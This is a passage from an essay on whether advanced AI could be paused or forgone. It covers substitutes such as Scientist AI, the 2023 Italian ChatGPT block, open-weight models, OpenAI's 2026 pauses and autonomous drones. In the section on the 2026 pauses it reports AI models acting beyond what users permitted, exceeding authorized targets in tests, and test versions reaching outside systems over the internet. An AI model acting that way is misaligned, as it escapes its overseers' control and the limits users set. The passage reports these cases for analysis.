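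As a research tool, Scientist AI could replace advanced agents where the benefits are most clearly absolute, such as in finding cures. It would not clean rooms or run a factory, and people would still have to do the experiments, which may be the slowest part of developing a drug. Bengio and colleagues also want to use it to check other AI systems, by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if it is too high. In this role it would be a safety technology, not a substitute, so it might increase demand for agents. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million in initial funding, a tiny fraction of what the largest AI companies spend. If Scientist AI arrives years after capable agents, many users will already depend on the agents.

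People could also keep using existing models during a pause in training. Of the four substitutes, only this one is already available at scale and at a known price. Firms often need years to reorganize around a new technology, so they may not yet have got most of the benefit from current models. But the substitute gets worse the earlier the pause begins and the longer it lasts. A permanent halt in 2023 would have left everyone with GPT-4. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model, released in September 2026, scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that GPT-4 had no realistic chance of solving.

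| Proposed substitute | What it could supply | What it would not supply |
|---|---|---|
| AI that assists people | More output from each worker, and income that stays with workers | Output without workers |
| Tool AI | Expert help, and automation of particular jobs | General labour without supervision |
| Scientist AI | Theories, predictions and checks on other systems | Physical work, or action without a person |
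| Existing models | The benefits users already get | New capabilities |

None of these would satisfy a government or company that wants to stay ahead of a rival with unrestricted AI.

### Italy without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the block at the end of the month, after OpenAI addressed those concerns. Economists have used this episode to study what happens when people suddenly lose an AI system, because they could compare programmers in Italy with those in neighbouring countries, who could still use ChatGPT.

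Kreitmeir and Raschky's early paper *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which they later replaced, studied about 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. This figure measures only how likely a developer was to publish a finished version of a program, which is a rare event, and it applies only to developers who listed an employer or other organization. The paper found no significant change in these developers' other activity, or in any activity by the remaining developers.

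The later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), reports less dramatic results. It compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy blocked ChatGPT and the four after. It found no significant effect on the overall quantity or quality of output. The chance that an Italian user closed an "issue" (a logged bug or request) on a given day did fall by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of about 1.4 per cent. Less experienced programmers produced more without ChatGPT, perhaps because it had been giving them wrong answers or distracting them.

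In a longer study, *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found a clearer loss. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. They estimate that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 per cent, measured by new projects, saved changes to code and proposed changes. Developers also took up fewer new programming languages. Both results are averages that include developers who had never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of all the developers had been using it, the average productivity loss per user would have been about 26 per cent.

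The two studies may not conflict, because a programmer who loses a tool can finish the week's work from habit but still fall behind later. Both suggest that ChatGPT was useful in 2023 but not indispensable.

Programmers also had a substitute. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that the block did not affect GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology. People could get around the block, too, with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Google searches about VPNs jumped in Italy on the first working day after the block, and use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where a user is, rose by about 9 per cent that week. Bonabi and colleagues think such evasion was too limited to change their results much.

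Italy's block lasted four weeks, covered one product and left its nearest competitors available. It is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a government took away all advanced AI in late 2026, when many more people rely on AI for many more tasks. Users did quickly start looking for another supplier, and the regulator and the company reached a settlement before the pressure had time to build.

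### Adoption, profit and open models

Firms have adopted AI much faster than they have profited from it. In a McKinsey survey published in November 2025, 88 per cent of respondents said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Only 39 per cent reported any effect on operating profit, and most of those put it at less than 5 per cent.

AI chatbots have had little measured effect on workers' pay either. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched official records for 2023 and 2024 with surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to change. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time on average, but the economists found essentially no effect on their earnings or hours. Gains in experiments on single tasks are usually larger. Bonabi and colleagues cite one in which programmers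 using Copilot completed a task about 56 per cent faster, and a field experiment in which programmers using it completed about 26 per cent more tasks. All these results come from older models, so they probably understate what current models can do.

Low profits don't prove that people could easily give AI up. If one law firm uses AI to draft contracts at half the cost, it makes more money, but if every firm does so, competition lowers the price of contracts and clients get most of the benefit. A ban would then hurt the clients even though the firms' accounts never showed a gain. But profits could also be low simply because many firms bought AI and found little use for it. Investors evidently expect more. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

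Open-weight models give customers a substitute supplier. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or "weights", so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and nobody can reliably recall it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, only about four months after OpenAI first released a model of that type. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind.

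If the leading companies were three months ahead of the open developers and they alone stopped training for a year, they would resume nine months behind, provided the open developers kept up their pace. The open developers might slow down, because some of them train their models partly on the output of the leaders' models. Still, limiting one supplier, or one country's suppliers, does little to reduce the total supply of AI for long. But a pause that covered everyone able to train a leading model would leave buyers with only the existing models.

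### The pauses of 2026

In late September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". In other words, the model sometimes did things its users had not permitted.

OpenAI's customers lost little by this decision because they could still use GPT-6 Astra, which had come out that month. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond an authorized target in tests with difficult or impossible tasks, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, had done so in 48 per cent of cases. By OpenAI's account, then, GPT-6 Astra did well in the area that had led the company to hold back the newer model.

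OpenAI also released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at its developer event a few weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out. It cost $2 per million tokens of input (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word), while GPT-6 Astra had cost $10. These figures are based on the prices Rojas lists and on the price changes between versions. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* reports that GPT-6.2 Sol kept its predecessor's prices and that Astra's fell by 20 per cent. GPT-6.2 Sol scores within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on one coding test at about a fifth of the cost, so for some work the cheaper model is a close substitute for the flagship.

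The restraint was also short. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but its customers got a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, only a few weeks later than planned. The decision therefore delayed the capability rather than withholding it. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI released it with limits on how people could use it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that stricter safeguards against hacking might hinder some legitimate security research.

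OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable models that autumn, after security incidents in which test versions had reached outside systems over the internet. Bloomberg reported in November that the company had recently resumed training after cutting the models off from the internet. The cutoff provided at least some of the safety of the pause while allowing training to continue. Substitutes can end a restraint as well as support it. This is not necessarily a failure, since the pause was supposed to last only until the company had better safeguards.

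In a September essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the whole AI industry to slow down. Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but Amodei's proposals for slowing down depended on coordination among companies and cooperation among governments. The US government could have required the companies to slow down, but President Trump said that month that the country would not slow its AI development.

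Both companies were still in the race in the second half of November. OpenAI claimed that its new model beat Anthropic's most powerful one on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic was days away from selling its shares to the public for the first time, and a company trying to win over investors has a particular reason not to fall behind.

These events don't contradict Barnett and colleagues, who accept that people can delay a technology. They also provide little support for the claim that people cannot forgo one, because nobody tried to forgo one. OpenAI held back for weeks, while it had a good older model to sell and planned to release a better one. A harder test would be whether a company or government could go years without building a clearly more capable system that it was able to build, while its rivals gained from theirs.

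### How much of the demand is for being ahead

Amodei's appeal makes sense if AI companies partly want an advantage over each other. Suppose a new model would bring a company $10 billion a year, with $7 billion coming from its rivals' customers and $3 billion from new uses. If the company holds back alone, it gives up all $10 billion and may also lose existing customers. If every company holds back, it gives up only the $3 billion. A verified agreement could therefore replace most of the benefit for the companies, but it would give customers who wanted the new uses no substitute.

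Barnett and colleagues appeal to both relative and absolute benefits. Keeping up with other nations is a relative benefit, while the cures, longer lives and material abundance they expect from full automation are absolute ones. Some people would therefore oppose even a worldwide ban that everyone obeyed, because they would want these absolute benefits whether or not they gained an advantage over others.

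The absolute benefits of advanced AI are hard to separate from the relative advantage it gives one country over another, because economic growth also produces power. Suppose one country's economy is twice the size of another's and grows by 2 per cent a year without advanced AI, while the smaller one uses it and grows by 10 per cent. The smaller economy would overtake the larger in a little over nine years. The larger country's citizens might be content with 2 per cent growth, but their government would worry about the army its rival could soon afford.

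The 10 per cent is only an illustration, and nobody has yet measured growth of that kind from AI. If AI raised annual growth by only half a percentage point, the same rival would need about 140 years to catch up, and a government would have time to wait and see. The pressure on a ban therefore depends heavily on how much AI speeds up growth. Governments will probably act on their forecasts, though, as Britain did when it overestimated what bombing could do to German morale.

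Nobody knows how much of the demand for advanced AI comes from wanting to be ahead of rivals. That share is probably large among governments that see AI as a military asset and among the leading AI companies, and small among patients and most ordinary users. An agreement to slow down would therefore have its best chance where a few rivals mainly fear one another and can check what the others are doing. Inspectors could look for the large data centres that train leading models, but they would find it much harder to tell what the computers inside were doing, or to notice that someone had learned to train an equally good model with less computing power.

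### Autonomous weapons

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon uses AI to select and attack targets without further human control. The usual substitute for an autonomous drone is one that a human pilot steers by radio while watching through its camera.

Remote human piloting is a poor substitute for AI when the enemy jams the radio signal. In February 2025 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organization, reported that between 60 and 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the pilots. Jamming was a major reason. Both armies responded by adding software that takes over near the end of the flight. The pilot picks a target, and the drone follows it by camera even if the signal disappears.

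Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wrote in March 2025 that such autonomy raises a drone's success rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. An army needs almost seven drones for each hit at a success rate of 15 per cent, but fewer than one and a half at 75 per cent. Results in combat vary widely and manufacturers have reason to exaggerate, but an army at war would find it hard to give up even half this improvement.

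A person still chooses the target for most of these drones. But with some further work, software that can follow a tank can also search for one. Jamming also gives armies a reason to allow this, since a pilot may lose the video feed before any target comes into view.

Fibre-optic control is a partial alternative. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries the pilot's commands, so a radio jammer can't interfere with them. The pilot also keeps a clear picture until impact. Russia began using these drones in significant numbers in 2024, and Ukraine followed. But the spool is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive or flies less far, and the cable can catch on trees or break.

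Each fibre-optic drone also needs its own pilot, the same limit as in the room-cleaning example. An army with 1,000 pilots can fly at most 1,000 of these drones at once. If the drones were autonomous, the number would depend mainly on how many its factories could build. Fibre-optic cable can therefore replace autonomy to resist jamming, but not to attack with more drones than an army has pilots. An army that only wanted to resist jamming could accept a ban on autonomous weapons more easily than one that also wanted to attack with more drones than it had pilots.

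In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his six properties to these weapons and found that some made states more likely to accept a rule and others made them less likely. On balance, he thought states were unlikely to agree soon to a specific rule or an early ban, especially because they did not yet know how effective the weapons would be. Captain Mahan gave much the same reason for rejecting the ban on gas shells in 1899. The war in Ukraine has since reduced this uncertainty, but it has done so by showing that some autonomy is very useful, which makes a ban even harder under Watts's scheme.

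Fear of retaliation may not help much either. Scharre and Lamberth argue that in wartime, armies hold back because they fear retaliation, not because of international disapproval. That fear restrained the use of gas in the Second World War partly because commanders thought a gas war would leave them no better off. An army that expects its autonomous drones to be better than the enemy's has less to fear from starting a drone war.

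Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the same 1980 agreement that produced the bans on blinding lasers and undetectable fragments. A group of government experts had until the agreement's review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of a possible new rule. Its drafts would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and limit the others, for example by restricting their targets, operating time and area of operation. An army could probably keep drones that follow a target chosen by a pilot, so such a rule would be closer to a limit on use than to a ban.

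Such a rule has wide support among states that don't expect to lead in these weapons. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a UN committee for a resolution urging the expert group to finish its work. Five voted against it, including the United States and Russia. The group decides by consensus, so a government that sees no substitute for autonomous weapons can keep a strict rule out of the text.
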